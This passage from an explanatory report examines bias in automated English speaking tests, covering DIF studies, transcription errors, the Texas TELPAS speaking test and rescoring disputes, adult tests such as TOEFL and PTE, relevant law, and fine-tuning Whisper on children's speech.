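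This explanation fits the accuracy better than the size of the effect. If the arrow simply pointed to good English, its cosine should be close to those for the higher levels, but in the second layer it is 0.48, twice the 0.24 for B2 or above. That layer has only 20 numbers, so a difference this large could be due to chance. It could also mean that the grader learned to reward phrases typical of Dutch speakers because most people who used them had high marks, in which case a Dutch speaker with weak English would score too high.

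Men and women had the same average mark, and the classifier could barely tell them apart in the text grader's second layer (51.8%). Yet the cosine for women was −0.11, about the same as the −0.10 for Gujarati speakers. A direction can therefore appear to affect the score even when it barely separates the groups, which is a reason not to read too much into the smaller figures.

### Why the two studies can both be right

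The Washington study found that audio language models respond to accent, while the Cambridge analysis found that a trained audio grader responded little to first language. Training may explain the difference. A grader fitted to examiners' marks learns to ignore features of the voice that did not affect those marks. A general-purpose model prompted for a rating has had no such correction, and may rely on associations between accent and ability in its training data. But a grader fitted to examiners' marks also learns any accent bias the examiners have.

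The studies also covered different speakers. Labroo and colleagues compared the two graders' sensitivity only for Dutch and Gujarati speakers, because the text grader did not encode the other first languages clearly enough. They did not look for Chinese or Nigerian speakers, the two groups that lost points in the Washington study. A grader could treat Dutch and Gujarati speakers fairly and still mark down Chinese and Nigerian speakers.

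Even the difference between the two Cambridge graders may come from their training data rather than the sound. The audio grader was trained on Speak & Improve recordings, so it may have had less chance than the text grader to learn that Dutch speakers did well in BULATS. Speak & Improve does not publish its speakers' first languages, so Labroo and colleagues could not repeat that part of the analysis on its recordings.

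Giving a trained grader the same scripts in different accents and comparing its marks would settle the question, but neither study did this. If the marks for content changed with the accent, the grader would be using something it should ignore, regardless of the angles inside it.

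## Whether equally able speakers get unequal scores

In a study of 15,000 American school pupils, equally able speakers of different first languages got different speaking scores, but almost all of the difference was already in the marks given by humans. The automated grader added very little, even though its recogniser made many more errors on Vietnamese speakers than on other pupils of the same age. Other researchers have found signs of bias in automated scores, though their results depend heavily on how they judged two speakers equally able.

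### Measuring the difference

Testing researchers call the raw difference between two groups' average scores impact. To measure differential item functioning (DIF), the difference that remains between equally able speakers, they sort test-takers into ability levels. At each level, they compare the average score of the group they are concerned about (the focal group) with that of a reference group, usually the largest one. They then combine the differences, giving most weight to the levels with most members of the focal group:

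SMD = Σ (share of focal group at level j) × (focal group's average at level j − reference group's average at level j)

This is the standardised mean difference (SMD). Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores gives an effect size, z, which is negative if the focal group scores lower than it should.

In this invented example, each group has 100 pupils and the question is worth 5 points.

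| Ability level | Focal group, pupils | Focal group, average score | Reference group, pupils | Reference group, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 80 | 2.0 | 20 | 2.2 |
| Higher | 20 | 3.8 | 80 | 4.0 |

The focal group averages 2.36 points and the reference group 3.64, a raw gap of 1.28 points. Most of this gap exists because the focal group has more weak speakers. The SMD is

0.8 × (2.0 − 2.2) + 0.2 × (3.8 − 4.0) = −0.20

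If the standard deviation is 1 point, z is also −0.20. ETS and other testing organisations conventionally call an effect size weak if it is below 0.17 in either direction, moderate from 0.17 to 0.25, and strong at 0.25 or more. If scores follow a bell curve, a z of −0.20 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 42nd.

### Why agreement with raters is not enough

A simpler check is to compare automated scores with human marks within each group. This shows whether the automated scores differ from the raters' marks, but not whether either is fair. For example, if raters mark down one of two equally able groups for its accent, automated scores that match those marks will be unfair to that group too.

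| Marked by | Group A | Group B | Group B, machine minus raters | Group B minus group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.0 | 2.7 | – | −0.3 |
| Grader 1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Grader 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | +0.3 | 0 |

Grader 1 passes the check because it reproduces the raters' bias. Grader 2 is the only one of the three that treats the groups equally, yet it fails.

*Monitoring the performance of human and automated scores for spoken responses* (Wang, Zechner and Sun, 2018) compared human scores with those from SpeechRater, which ETS uses for the TOEFL, an English test that many universities require of foreign applicants. According to Kwako's (2023) dissertation, *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment*, the automated scores diverged from the human ones for several native-language groups. One explanation Wang and colleagues considered was that SpeechRater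 gave too few very high and very low scores.

This could produce differences between groups. Suppose that an automated grader moves every mark a fifth of the way towards 3. A group that averages 4 from human raters will average 3.8 from the grader, and a group that averages 2 will average 2.2. The grader seems to favour the second group, although any two candidates with the same human mark get the same automated mark. Strong speakers lose marks whatever their first language. Wang and colleagues thought that more research was needed to test this explanation.

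When the pandemic forced test candidates in Hong Kong to wear surgical masks, ETS researchers studied whether the masks affected automated scores. *Do face masks introduce bias in speech technologies?* (Loukina, Evanini and colleagues, 2020) compared 297 masked candidates with 300 who had taken the same test unmasked a few months earlier and had a similar mix of first languages. A classifier could detect the masks from the sound with 78.3% accuracy, and masked candidates paused slightly more often. But the average automated scores were almost identical (2.80 with masks and 2.79 without), and the masks did not affect the size of the machine's errors among candidates with the same human score.

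That last check would miss a bias that the raters and the machine shared. But Loukina and colleagues also found no difference between the two groups' marks for reading, listening and writing, or between their human marks for speaking, so a shared bias against masks is unlikely. Accents are much harder to study in this way, because researchers can't randomly assign candidates a first language.

### The study of 15,000 pupils

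Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, used recordings from ELPA21, a test that seven American states give to pupils learning English. Human raters mark the speaking section of the real test, but for the study Amazon's recogniser transcribed the recordings and a grader based on the language model BERT marked the transcripts. The researchers trained the grader on half the pupils and tested it on the other half.

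The pupils spoke ten first languages or groups of related languages: Spanish, Marshallese, Russian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Mandarin, Hindi, Mayan, Persian and Swahili. Some of these labels are loose, and the "Hindi" group, for example, had more Punjabi speakers than Hindi speakers. Each pupil answered a short, a medium and a long speaking question. The researchers matched pupils on ability by dividing them into ten levels based on their reading, writing and listening results. The matching did not use the speaking marks, so a bias in those marks could not affect it.

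| | Grades 2–3 | Grades 9–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 8,377 | 6,623 |
| Average WER (%) | 20.5 | 16.5 |
| L1 DIF in human scores | about 0.11 | 0.196 |
| Added by the automated grader | no significant change | 0.025 |

Each DIF figure is the average of nine absolute differences, one between each of the other L1 groups and Spanish speakers. For the older pupils, the human scores had moderate DIF. The automated grader increased it by about an eighth, to roughly 0.22, which is still moderate. This increase of 0.025 standard deviations is statistically significant but makes almost no practical difference. No single L1 group's DIF differed significantly between human and automated scores.

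Averaging the absolute sizes of the differences can mislead readers about which groups are disadvantaged. In grades 9 to 12, nearly all other groups did better than Spanish speakers of the same ability, so Spanish speakers' low speaking marks may account for most of the 0.196 average. Spanish speakers made up 82.7% of all ELPA21 test-takers that year. Among younger pupils, Marshallese and Mayan speakers were disadvantaged, with moderate to strong differences from Spanish speakers.

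The DIF was also larger for longer answers. Among older pupils, human scores showed 0.184 more L1 DIF on the long question than on the short one. The automated grader also added the most DIF on the long question (0.032), even though its scores there correlated better with human raters' scores (0.885) than two raters' scores did with each other (0.841).

### Whether transcription errors drove the scores

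The recogniser's error rate did differ by first language in grades 9 to 12. Its WER was 26.3% for Vietnamese speakers and 9.1% for Arabic speakers, both significantly different from the average for all first-language groups. Kwako had adjusted these figures for pupils' overall English proficiency, so weaker English does not explain the Vietnamese result. Recognisers from Google and Microsoft also performed poorly on Vietnamese speakers. In grades 2 to 3, the differences between first languages were not significant.

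Even so, Kwako and colleagues think transcription errors are unlikely to have raised or lowered scores. The human raters listened to the recordings, while the automated grader had only the transcripts. If Vietnamese speakers had lost many points because of bad transcripts, their automated scores should have been significantly lower than their human ones, but they were not. Recognition errors are also a poor explanation for the DIF against older Spanish speakers, because it was already present in the human scores.

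This is good evidence against a large effect in this system, though the grader may have learned to allow for the errors. The half of the data used to train it included flawed transcripts and human marks for about 200 Vietnamese speakers in grades 9 to 12. The researchers had also included every eligible pupil from the smaller groups but only some of the Spanish speakers. A grader trained on an ordinary year's answers would have proportionally fewer examples from Vietnamese speakers and might be less able to allow for the errors.

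Two biases could also have cancelled out. Perhaps the raters took points off Vietnamese speakers for their accent, while the automated grader was less affected by accent but took off a similar number of points for mistranscribed words. Human and automated scores would then match even though transcription errors had lowered the automated scores. To separate these effects, researchers would have to run the same grader on human and automatic transcripts of the same answers, as Johnson and colleagues did with the stories from Atlanta.

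Kwako had human transcripts for only 1,000 pupils, 50 for each combination of first language and grade band. The transcripts covered the short and medium questions but not the long one, where the DIF was largest, so nobody knows whether the error-rate gap was larger there too. When the context made a pupil's meaning clear, Kwako transcribed the intended word. If a pupil meant "clothing" but it sounded like "closing", the transcript had "clothing", and "closing" in the recogniser's output counted as an error. This suits a study of harm to pupils' content marks, but the error rate then combines the recogniser's failures with mispronunciations that a person might also have misheard.

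The DIF measure can miss some kinds of harm. If transcription errors lower the scores of a group's best speakers and raise those of its weakest, the group's average may not change. Random errors that raise or lower individual pupils' scores also cancel out in a group average, but they matter to a pupil close to the pass mark.

### What blank transcripts can hide

The 2022 pilot by Kwako and colleagues shows how excluding answers that a speech recogniser fails to transcribe can remove evidence of harm before researchers look for it. They collected 10,147 answers to one short question from pupils in grades 2 and 3, and left out the 642 (6.3%) for which Google's recogniser returned nothing. Some of these recordings were silent, but in others the pupil had spoken, sometimes in a whisper, and the recogniser had not detected any speech.

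The remaining 9,505 answers showed no significant DIF by gender or home language. But a pupil who whispers a correct answer and gets a blank transcript might get 0 points in a live test. Suppose two equally able groups take a question like this one, and in each group 77% of pupils deserve 2 points, 16% deserve 1 and 7% deserve 0. Suppose also that the recogniser returns a blank for 4% of the first group and 12% of the second, regardless of how good the answers are.

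| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Average without the blanks | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Average if blanks get 0 | 1.63 | 1.50 |

There is no differential item functioning (DIF) when blank answers are removed, but scoring them as 0 produces moderate DIF for the second group (z of about −0.19). The pilot's figures by home language exclude blank answers, so they cannot be used to tell whether blanks were more common in some groups. Blank answers would not cause this DIF if they went to a human rater.

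Even without the blanks, the result was less clear than "no significant DIF" suggests. The strongest sign of a difference was in how difficult the question was for Vietnamese speakers compared with Spanish speakers (p = 0.0025). Because the researchers made 14 comparisons, only a p-value below 0.0018 would have been significant. The test does not show which group found the question harder.

### Bias in a pronunciation scorer

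Duolingo, which sells an online English test that universities accept, found clearer signs of bias in an experimental pronunciation scorer. Cai, Naismith and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an Automatic Pronunciation Scorer*, trained it on recordings of about 30 seconds each from 1,312 test-takers, which experts had rated from 1 to 6. The scorer uses Whisper's transcript as the text the speaker should have pronounced. If Whisper gets a word wrong, the scorer compares even a correct pronunciation with the sounds of the wrong word.

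To look for bias, they fitted this equation for each group:

automatic score = b₀ + b₁ × group + b₂ × human rating

Here "group" is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. If b₁ is negative, members get lower automatic scores than other people with the same human rating. The scorer showed no clear gender bias, but b₁ was negative for two of the 14 language groups and for people who used Windows computers instead of Macs.

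Cai and colleagues think the scorer learned these biases from its training data. Windows users had lower human ratings on average and slightly noisier recordings, so the scorer may have come to treat poor sound as a sign of poor pronunciation. It may have done the same with features of some accents. A grader that treats low recogniser confidence as a sign of weak English has the same problem.

Some of the Windows effect may come from the method, however. Human ratings contain errors, so matching people on a rating does not match them perfectly on ability. If one group is weaker on average, its members will also tend to be slightly weaker than other people with the same rating. Even a perfectly fair scorer would then appear to have a bias of about

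average difference in ability × (1 − reliability of the ratings)

The ratings of Windows and Mac users differed by 0.48 standard deviations, and the reliability of a single rating was about 0.85, so the false bias would be about −0.07. Every scorer that Duolingo tested had a negative b₁ for Windows users, which fits this explanation. But the new scorer's b₁ was more negative than the others', so it probably had some real bias.

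The same calculation gives a smaller false bias for language groups whose ratings were close to average. For speakers of Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi, an example Cai and colleagues give, it would be only about −0.02. But with 14 language groups and a 5% significance level, about 0.7 groups would show a significant bias by chance, so one of the two results could easily be a false alarm.

Imperfect matching could also explain some of the DIF that Kwako and colleagues found for younger Mayan speakers, who scored far below Spanish speakers in reading, writing and listening. It can hardly explain the result for Marshallese speakers, who scored almost the same as Spanish speakers in those skills.

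Duolingo did not use this version of the scorer in its test. Duolingo's blog post about the work, *New research in Language Learning*, describes changes to the training data and says an updated version is now in use, but gives no new bias figures.

### Correlations within small groups

Some researchers check fairness by measuring how closely automated scores correlate with human marks within each first-language group. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) did this for 130 learners from ten places in Asia who acted out a conversation about a part-time job. The automated score combined four timing features, such as the share of time spent pausing, with the recogniser's confidence. Its correlation with human fluency ratings ranged from 0.40 for Taiwanese speakers to 0.94 for Thai speakers.

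Despite the apparently serious inequality, Uehara concludes that the figures cannot show whether the scorer works better for some groups than for others. The groups had only 18 to 20 people each, and the 95% confidence interval for the Taiwanese group (−0.16 to 0.85) overlaps with that of every other group. Four more groups had four people each, too few for a stable estimate.

A larger sample would make the correlations more precise, but they still would not show whether the scorer marked a whole group down, as with the children in speechocean762. A low correlation means only that the scores rank members of the group poorly, which can happen because the members are all about equally fluent.

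### Human raters as the yardstick

Most of these studies treat human marks as correct, either to train the grader or to match speakers. But human raters respond to accents too. Kwako cites a study by Winke and colleagues (2013) in which raters were more lenient towards test-takers whose language background they shared. Kwako also cites a research review by Lindemann and Subtirelu (2013), which found that listeners' ratings of foreign-accented speech often had little to do with how much of it they could write down correctly. Kwako warns that these studies may not have allowed properly for differences in the speakers' proficiency.

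Kwako expected rater bias to be stronger for older pupils, who sound more like adults, and for longer answers, which let raters hear more of each accent. The human scores fitted this prediction, but that does not show that raters were reacting to accents. Longer answers also reveal more of the real differences in vocabulary and grammar, and older pupils differ more in where they went to school and when they arrived in the United States.

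The text-only grader could not detect an accent, yet its scores had just as much DIF. Kwako and colleagues conclude that pupils with identical transcripts could not have got different scores on average because of their first language. This is certainly true of the automated scores, but it does not rule out bias among the raters. The grader was trained on their marks, and a transcript can contain traces of a speaker's first language, as Labroo and colleagues found. If raters marked down one group, the grader could have learned to mark down the words and phrases typical of that group.

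Using more raters solves only part of the problem. In the recordings that Uehara used, the ratings of any two people had an average correlation of just 0.39. But about 80 people had rated each speaker, and the reliability of their average is

80 × r / (1 + 79 × r) ≈ 0.98

where r, the reliability of a single rater, is 0.371. Disagreements between individuals largely cancel out in such an average. A prejudice that most of the raters share does not, and because it makes their ratings more alike, it can even make the average look more reliable.

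Matching speakers on reading, writing and listening avoids relying on speaking raters, but people can speak a language better than they read it, or the reverse. A teenager who learned English mainly from friends, for example, may speak fluently but read badly. If such learners are more common among speakers of one language, that group will have positive DIF even on a fair speaking test. Researchers can be more confident of a bias if it appears both when they match speakers on other skills and when they match them on marks from raters with varied language backgrounds.

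### Which effects of an accent a test may count

Many language testers would object that equal scores are not always the goal. Speaking includes making yourself understood, so a test should give a lower mark to a candidate whom listeners struggle to follow, even if their grammar and vocabulary are excellent. The CEFR's descriptions of pronunciation include intelligibility. If speakers of one language are harder to understand on average, their pronunciation marks should be lower on average than those of equally good readers from other groups, and a study that matches candidates on reading would report the difference as differential item functioning (DIF).

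Cai and colleagues defend a version of this position. They want tests to measure whether listeners understand the speaker, and they reject the older idea that learners should sound like native speakers from Britain or the United States. Munro and Derwing (2006), whose work they cite, found that listeners had more trouble when speakers confused sounds that distinguish many English words than when they confused sounds that distinguish few. For example, saying "light" for "right" is more likely to change the meaning of a sentence than saying "dis" for "this".

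This is a good reason to mark pronunciation, but it justifies taking points off for an accent only where the accent makes speech harder for people to understand. Duolingo's earlier grader used the recogniser's confidence as a stand-in for intelligibility, reasoning that it shows how far software can "understand" the speaker. But a recogniser can misrecognise sounds that people accept, such as the Hindi speakers' vowel in "boy", and a test that takes points off for them measures the software's limitations.

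An automated test can penalize a learner several times for one pronunciation error. Suppose a learner says "rice" without its final consonant, a human listener hears "rye", and the speech recognizer transcribes it that way. The learner should lose points for pronunciation. But the grader may also deduct points for vocabulary and for relevance to a question about dinner, although the learner knew the right word and used it. An examiner who heard the whole sentence would probably have worked out what the learner meant and deducted points only once.

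Testers also have to decide whose understanding counts. A rater who has taught in Vietnam may easily understand a Vietnamese accent that a rater from rural Ohio cannot, and each could reasonably claim to be judging intelligibility. The raters in Uehara's data judged how well learners would communicate with other non-native speakers, which is a sensible standard for a job in an international company. A test for nurses in one English-speaking country might need listeners like the patients there. Until testers specify the listeners, researchers cannot say whether a lower score for an accent is a bias or a correct measurement.

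## Automated speaking tests in use and the cost of a wrong score

Until 2018, teachers in Texas rated the spoken English of pupils who were learning the language. Then the state moved the speaking test to computers, with software doing most of the marking, and the share of pupils in grades 4 to 12 who reached the top level fell from about half to about 10%. The software's mistakes probably explain only a small part of the fall, because human scorers who rechecked disputed tests usually left the score unchanged. But many teachers blame the software, and some pupils did get scores that were too low. The same can happen to adults who need a test result for a visa or a university place.

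### The change in Texas

The Texas Tribune's *After six years of low scores for students learning English* gives the fullest public account of the test, called TELPAS. About a million pupils take it each spring. It rates their listening, speaking, reading and writing separately as beginning, intermediate, advanced or advanced high.

The state changed almost everything about the speaking part at once. The table also draws on two of the Texas Education Agency's manuals for the test, *Technical Digest 2020–2021* and *Technical Digest 2023–2024*.

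| | Before 2018 | From 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Talk with a teacher, or classroom speech over the year | Recorded answers to prompts, with a limit of 45 or 90 seconds |
| Marked by | A trained teacher at the school | Software, with some answers going to human scorers |
| Standard | Written descriptions of each level | Minimum scores for each level, set in summer 2018 |
| Pupils at the top level, grades 4–12 | About half | About 10% |

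The state agency defends the new test. A spokesperson told the Tribune that results often shift when a state starts evaluating everyone in a standardised way, and that speaking and writing are naturally harder than listening and reading. The agency also says that people train and monitor the software, that a technical advisory council approved it, and that it passes answers it can't handle to a human scorer. In 2024, at least 25% of speaking and writing tests went to human scorers, compared with 17 to 23% in the previous six years.

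For speaking, part of that share is a random check. In 2024, human scorers marked a random 15% of answers, and their totals correlated with the software's at 0.82 to 0.90, depending on the grade. Even with correlations this high, the software could give one group lower marks than human scorers would. The check covered more than 146,000 responses, enough for the agency to calculate the average difference between human and automatic scores for each home language. For speaking, the digest gives only the correlations by grade band.

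### Why the recogniser can't explain the whole fall

Teachers may have rated pupils generously before 2018. They knew the pupils and could consider their best moments from a whole year of lessons. The state last audited teachers' speaking ratings in 2011, so nobody can say how accurate the ratings were just before the change. The Texas Education Agency warns against comparing speaking results from before 2018 with later ones.

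The results in the other parts of the test also suggest that a speaking score can be low for reasons that have nothing to do with speech recognition. If the four levels count as 1 to 4, the average in speaking in 2024 was between 2.20 and 2.42 in each grade from 4 to 12. In writing, where there is no speech to recognise, it was between 2.17 and 2.54. In listening, it was between 2.65 and 3.10. (Software also marks most of the writing, so the comparison says nothing about automated marking in general.)

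Adding up the pupil counts in the Texas Education Agency's *Frequency Distribution of Scale Scores* (2025) gives these results for spring 2025:

| Grades | Lowest possible speaking score (%) | Advanced or higher in speaking (%) | Top level in speaking (%) | Top level in listening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 3.9 | 46.7 | 7.7 | 29.6 |
| 6–8 | 4.8 | 39.5 | 4.5 | 33.4 |
| 9–12 | 23.9 | 42.4 | 7.9 | 23.3 |

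Nearly a quarter of high-school pupils got the lowest possible speaking score on TELPAS, while fewer than 1% got the lowest listening score. Most of the pupils with the lowest speaking score probably said nothing. In 2024, the median answer from pupils at the beginning level lasted 0.0 seconds in every grade band. Some of these pupils had presumably just arrived in the country, and others may not have tried, since they don't need to pass TELPAS to graduate. A few may have spoken too quietly for the software to detect, as some young children did in Kwako and colleagues' pilot.

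In spring 2026, a pupil in grades 6 to 8 needed 32 of 36 points for the top level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Raw Score Conversion Table* (2026). The 2025 scale had the same number of steps, and the median pupil in each of those grades was nine points short of the top level. Half the pupils had previously reached that level, so software errors could account for the fall only if they had taken nine points from the median pupil. In that case, human scorers who marked the same recordings would have raised the score nearly every time.

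Human scorers raised the scores of 13% of the speaking tests that the state reviewed in 2022 and 9% in 2023. Schools had requested these reviews and had good reason to pick tests whose scores looked too low, so the share of all tests that would get a higher score is probably smaller. The human scorers heard the same recordings and used the same standard as the automated system, so the rescoring doesn't measure the effect of the new task. A shy pupil who talks freely with a teacher but freezes in front of a microphone would get a low score from both the automated system and a human scorer.

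### What the rescoring shows

Spring Branch, a school district in Houston, sent in more than 800 speaking tests for rescoring in 2022, and more than a third received higher scores. The next year, about half did. The district's head of assessment told the Tribune that the automated scoring system "leaves a lot to be desired for its accuracy".

These rates cover only challenged scores, so the share of all scores that are wrong could be much lower than a third or a half. Suppose 500 of 10,000 pupils have scores that are too low. Teachers, who know the pupils, challenge 200 scores and are right about 100 of them. Half of the challenged scores go up, although only 5% of all scores were too low, and the other 400 pupils with wrong scores get no correction. Spring Branch may have been better than other districts at choosing which scores to challenge, or its pupils may have had more trouble with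 the software.

The fee for a review makes schools more selective about requesting one. A review costs $50 unless the score goes up, so Spring Branch's unsuccessful requests in 2022 could have cost it around $25,000. Schools across the state request reviews of fewer than 1% of tests. Until recently, they usually had to choose which tests to submit without hearing the recordings.

Some scores would rise on review even if a person had given the first score, because two careful scorers often disagree by a point. But software had given the first score in more than 95% of the tests whose scores rose. If software had scored about 80% of the tests sent for review, its scores would have been nearly five times as likely to rise as human scores. Schools may have challenged automatic scores more often, though, so the real difference could be much smaller.

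### Accent, vocabulary and the length of an answer

Edith Treviño, a consultant who helps pupils prepare for TELPAS, worries that the software penalises fluent pupils who have an accent, mix in words from their first language or don't use academic vocabulary. Only the penalty for an accent would clearly be a marking fault, because a human scorer who followed the rules would also take points off for the other two. The Texas Education Agency's *2020 TELPAS Grades 9–12 Speaking Scoring Guide* (2020) allows the best speakers to mispronounce words as long as this rarely interferes with communication, but says they should use "abstract and content-based vocabulary". Bryan ISD's *TELPAS Online Speaking Assessment Rubrics*, a Texas school district's notes for teachers, lists use of the first language among the five criteria.

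Pupils with higher scores also speak for longer. On questions with a 90-second limit, the median answer in grades 9 to 12 was 52.6 seconds at the top level and 28.3 seconds at the level below. On the 45-second questions, the figures were 18.4 and 7.7 seconds. Better speakers usually have more to say, so this is not evidence of a fault. But Gao and colleagues' grader relied on length more than examiners did, and a grader that did the same here would give too low a score to a pupil who answers a simple question correctly in one sentence. Treviño complains that many of the prompts are this simple, and compares some of them to asking a pupil to identify an orange.

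No published result separates the effect of accent from other factors. To do that, the Texas agency would have to compare human and automatic scores for pupils with different first languages. Kwako and colleagues made this comparison for seven other states and found that the software added very little to the differences already present in the human scores. Texas uses its own test and scoring software, so that result may not apply there.

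### What has changed since 2024

The biggest change for pupils is that they no longer need the top level in all four parts to pass. Since 2024, a pupil who reaches it in three parts can pass with the advanced level in the fourth. In 2025, only 6.7% of pupils in grades 4 to 12 reached the top level in speaking, but 42.5% reached at least the advanced level. Among pupils who reach the top level in the other three parts, a speaking score that is a few points too low therefore keeps far fewer from passing than it used to.

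*State Test Reporting Updates 2024-2025*, from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional support centres for schools, announced that teachers and parents would also get access to recordings of pupils' answers from the spring 2025 test. This should help schools choose which scores to challenge, so a higher success rate in later reviews would not necessarily mean that the software had become worse.

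The speaking scores have not recovered. Texas will introduce a new test with five levels in 2028–29 and use transitional versions with the existing four levels until then, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas Assessment Program Updates for the 2026–2027 School Year*. The share of pupils at the top level is likely to change again in 2029, and that change will be as hard to interpret as the last one.

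Texas treats borderline essays more carefully than borderline speech. Since December 2025, human scorers have rescored long written answers in the state's main reading and writing exams whenever a pupil is one point below the next level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. In the 2025 speaking test, 5,482 pupils in grades 6 to 8 were one point below the top level, compared with 12,600 who reached it.

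### What a low score costs a pupil

Pupils have to take TELPAS every year until they qualify as proficient in English, so a wrong score can delay them by a year or more. Many schools put these pupils in extra English classes, which can clash with optional subjects and advanced courses. Jennifer Phillips, who has taught bilingual pupils in Texas for two decades, told the Tribune that teachers may also hesitate to recommend a pupil who is still in English classes for advanced courses. State law does not require this, but Phillips says it is common. Pupils who miss those courses have weaker university applications.

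A wrong score can also hurt a student's confidence, especially when a teenager who speaks English all day is officially rated as not proficient. Schools have less to lose, since TELPAS makes up 3% of a school's rating, and some don't make preparing for it a priority.

A score that is too high also does harm, because the pupil may lose language support they still need. Nobody is likely to ask for a review of such a score, so the rescoring figures contain almost no information about how often this happens.

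### How the main adult tests are marked

The three best-known computer-marked tests for adults use people in different ways. ETS began combining human ratings with scores from its SpeechRater software for the TOEFL speaking section in 2019, and redesigned the test in January 2026. Pearson marked PTE Academic entirely by software for years, then began having people judge the content of some answers too in 2025. Duolingo marks its English test automatically and uses people mainly to check recordings for cheating.

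A person who rates the content of a PTE answer can notice that the candidate said "rice" and not "nice", but someone who watches a Duolingo recording for signs of cheating has no reason to correct the mark.

The published evidence on fairness is a poor guide to the tests that candidates take now. Wang and colleagues compared SpeechRater with human raters and found differences for several first languages, but their study dates from 2018, before ETS redesigned the TOEFL. Duolingo's researchers published a check of a pronunciation scorer across 14 language groups, but the company had not put that scorer into its test. Pearson has long cited high correlations between its software and human raters, but these are of little use for judging fairness.

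Universities are in a position to ask for more information about these tests. Martin (2026) reported in *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital* that speakers at an admissions conference organised by Pearson said universities should ask why a test uses AI and expect openness about how it works. To judge fairness, a university would need the recogniser's word error rate for each large first-language group, and the average difference between that group's scores and those of other candidates of the same ability.

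An adult's test score can decide whether they may study, work or live in another country. The University of Gothenburg's *Is the use of AI for Language Assessments Reliable Enough?* (2026) describes a doctoral dissertation that found significant shortcomings in automated language assessment, especially in high-stakes tests like these.

### A fluent speaker who failed

The best-known dispute concerns Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet and native English speaker who wanted to stay in Australia. The Guardian reported in August 2017 that she had scored 74 on the speaking part of PTE Academic and needed 79. Pearson denied that anything was wrong with the test or its scoring and pointed out that the Australian government had set a high bar for permanent residence.

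The case shows that a native speaker can fail, but not why. The speaker's Irish accent may have caused recognition errors, as Irish accents did in Metzger and colleagues' comparison. But PTE also marks fluency, so a native speaker who pauses to think or restarts a sentence can lose points even if the recogniser gets every word right. Newspapers also don't report on the native speakers who pass. To find the cause, someone would have to compare the recording with the transcript and have trained raters mark the recording without knowing the original score.

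### What the law and professional standards require

The European Union's AI Act classes several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including systems that decide who gets into an institution, evaluate what people have learned or assess which level of education they should receive. Software that marks an admissions test would normally count as high-risk. A separate high-risk entry covers AI that authorities use to examine visa and residence permit applications, but it less clearly covers a private language test that only supplies one of the documents.

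A company that sells a high-risk system has to examine its training data for possible biases, state how accurate the system is, and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act sets no limit on error-rate gaps or score bias, so a company could meet its duty to look for bias and still sell a biased test.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for educational systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

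European data protection law, which has applied since 2018, may help some candidates. It limits when a computer alone can make a decision that seriously affects someone. When such a decision is allowed, the person can usually ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about credit scores, that producing a score can itself count as the decision if others rely on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a language test with a fixed pass mark, even if a university says its admissions staff make the decision.

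US federal law requires states to test English learners every year. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars schools that receive federal money from discriminating by national origin, but people who sue under it have to show that the discrimination was intentional. That would be difficult if it came from a speech recogniser that nobody had checked.

Testing organisations in the US also follow the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three professional associations. Under the 2014 edition, developers should document the reasoning and evidence behind an automated scoring method and investigate whether scores mean the same thing for different groups. The standards are not law, but a university or state agency can reasonably cite them to demand such evidence before buying a test. Ofqual goes further, with guidelines against deciding a result by AI alone.

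### Appeals and retakes

An appeal can correct a recognition error only if a person listens to the recording, because the same software will usually give the same answer the same score. Texas uses people for rescoring, and the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events* page still provides for rescoring of TELPAS speaking answers, but the school district must request it. A family whose school doesn't want to risk the fee is worse off than one in Spring Branch. Adults apply for themselves, and both ETS and Pearson have offered to rescore speaking answers for a fee.

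Most adults who narrowly fail take the test again. A retake usually helps if the low score was bad luck, but it does little for a candidate whose accent the recogniser mishandles every time. Suppose a candidate deserves a score two points above the pass mark, and random errors have a standard deviation of three points.

| | Fails the first time (%) | Fails twice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 25 | 6 |
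| Random errors, and four points lost to accent every time | 75 | 56 |

The first candidate will almost certainly pass within two attempts. The second deserves the same score but will probably pay for two tests and fail both, and may miss an application deadline while waiting for the result. A pupil in Texas has to wait until the following spring to try again.

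## Reducing the errors and catching those that remain

A candidate whose accent the recogniser mishandles gains little from a retake, so the people who build and run the test have to fix the problem. They can lower error rates most by training the recogniser on speech like their candidates', though this can leave the weakest speakers worse off. Correcting scores afterwards is harder to justify. Human examiners can fix many of the remaining mistakes, but only in the answers sent to them.

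### Training the recogniser on children and learners

The simplest step is to compare recognisers on candidates' own recordings before choosing one. Kwako did this with three commercial services in late 2022. For pupils in grades 9 to 12, the least accurate had a word error rate (WER) of 27.3% and the other two had 15.4% and 16.5%. All three did worst on Vietnamese speakers, with WERs of 39.3%, 23.8% and 26.3%. A better service would have made many fewer errors on these pupils' speech, but still more than on any other group's.

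Developers can go further and fine-tune a recogniser on the kind of speech they expect. Jain, Barcovschi and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Adaptation of Whisper models to child speech recognition*. They fine-tuned one copy of Whisper-large-v2 on 55 hours of American children talking to a science tutor (the MyST collection) and another on 10 hours of British children's speech (PFSTAR).

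| Recordings tested | WER before (%) | After American training (%) | After British training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American children, science tutor | 25.0 | 12.3 | 15.8 |
| British children | 73.7 | 10.9 | 2.9 |
| American children reading aloud (CMU Kids) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| Adults reading audiobooks | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

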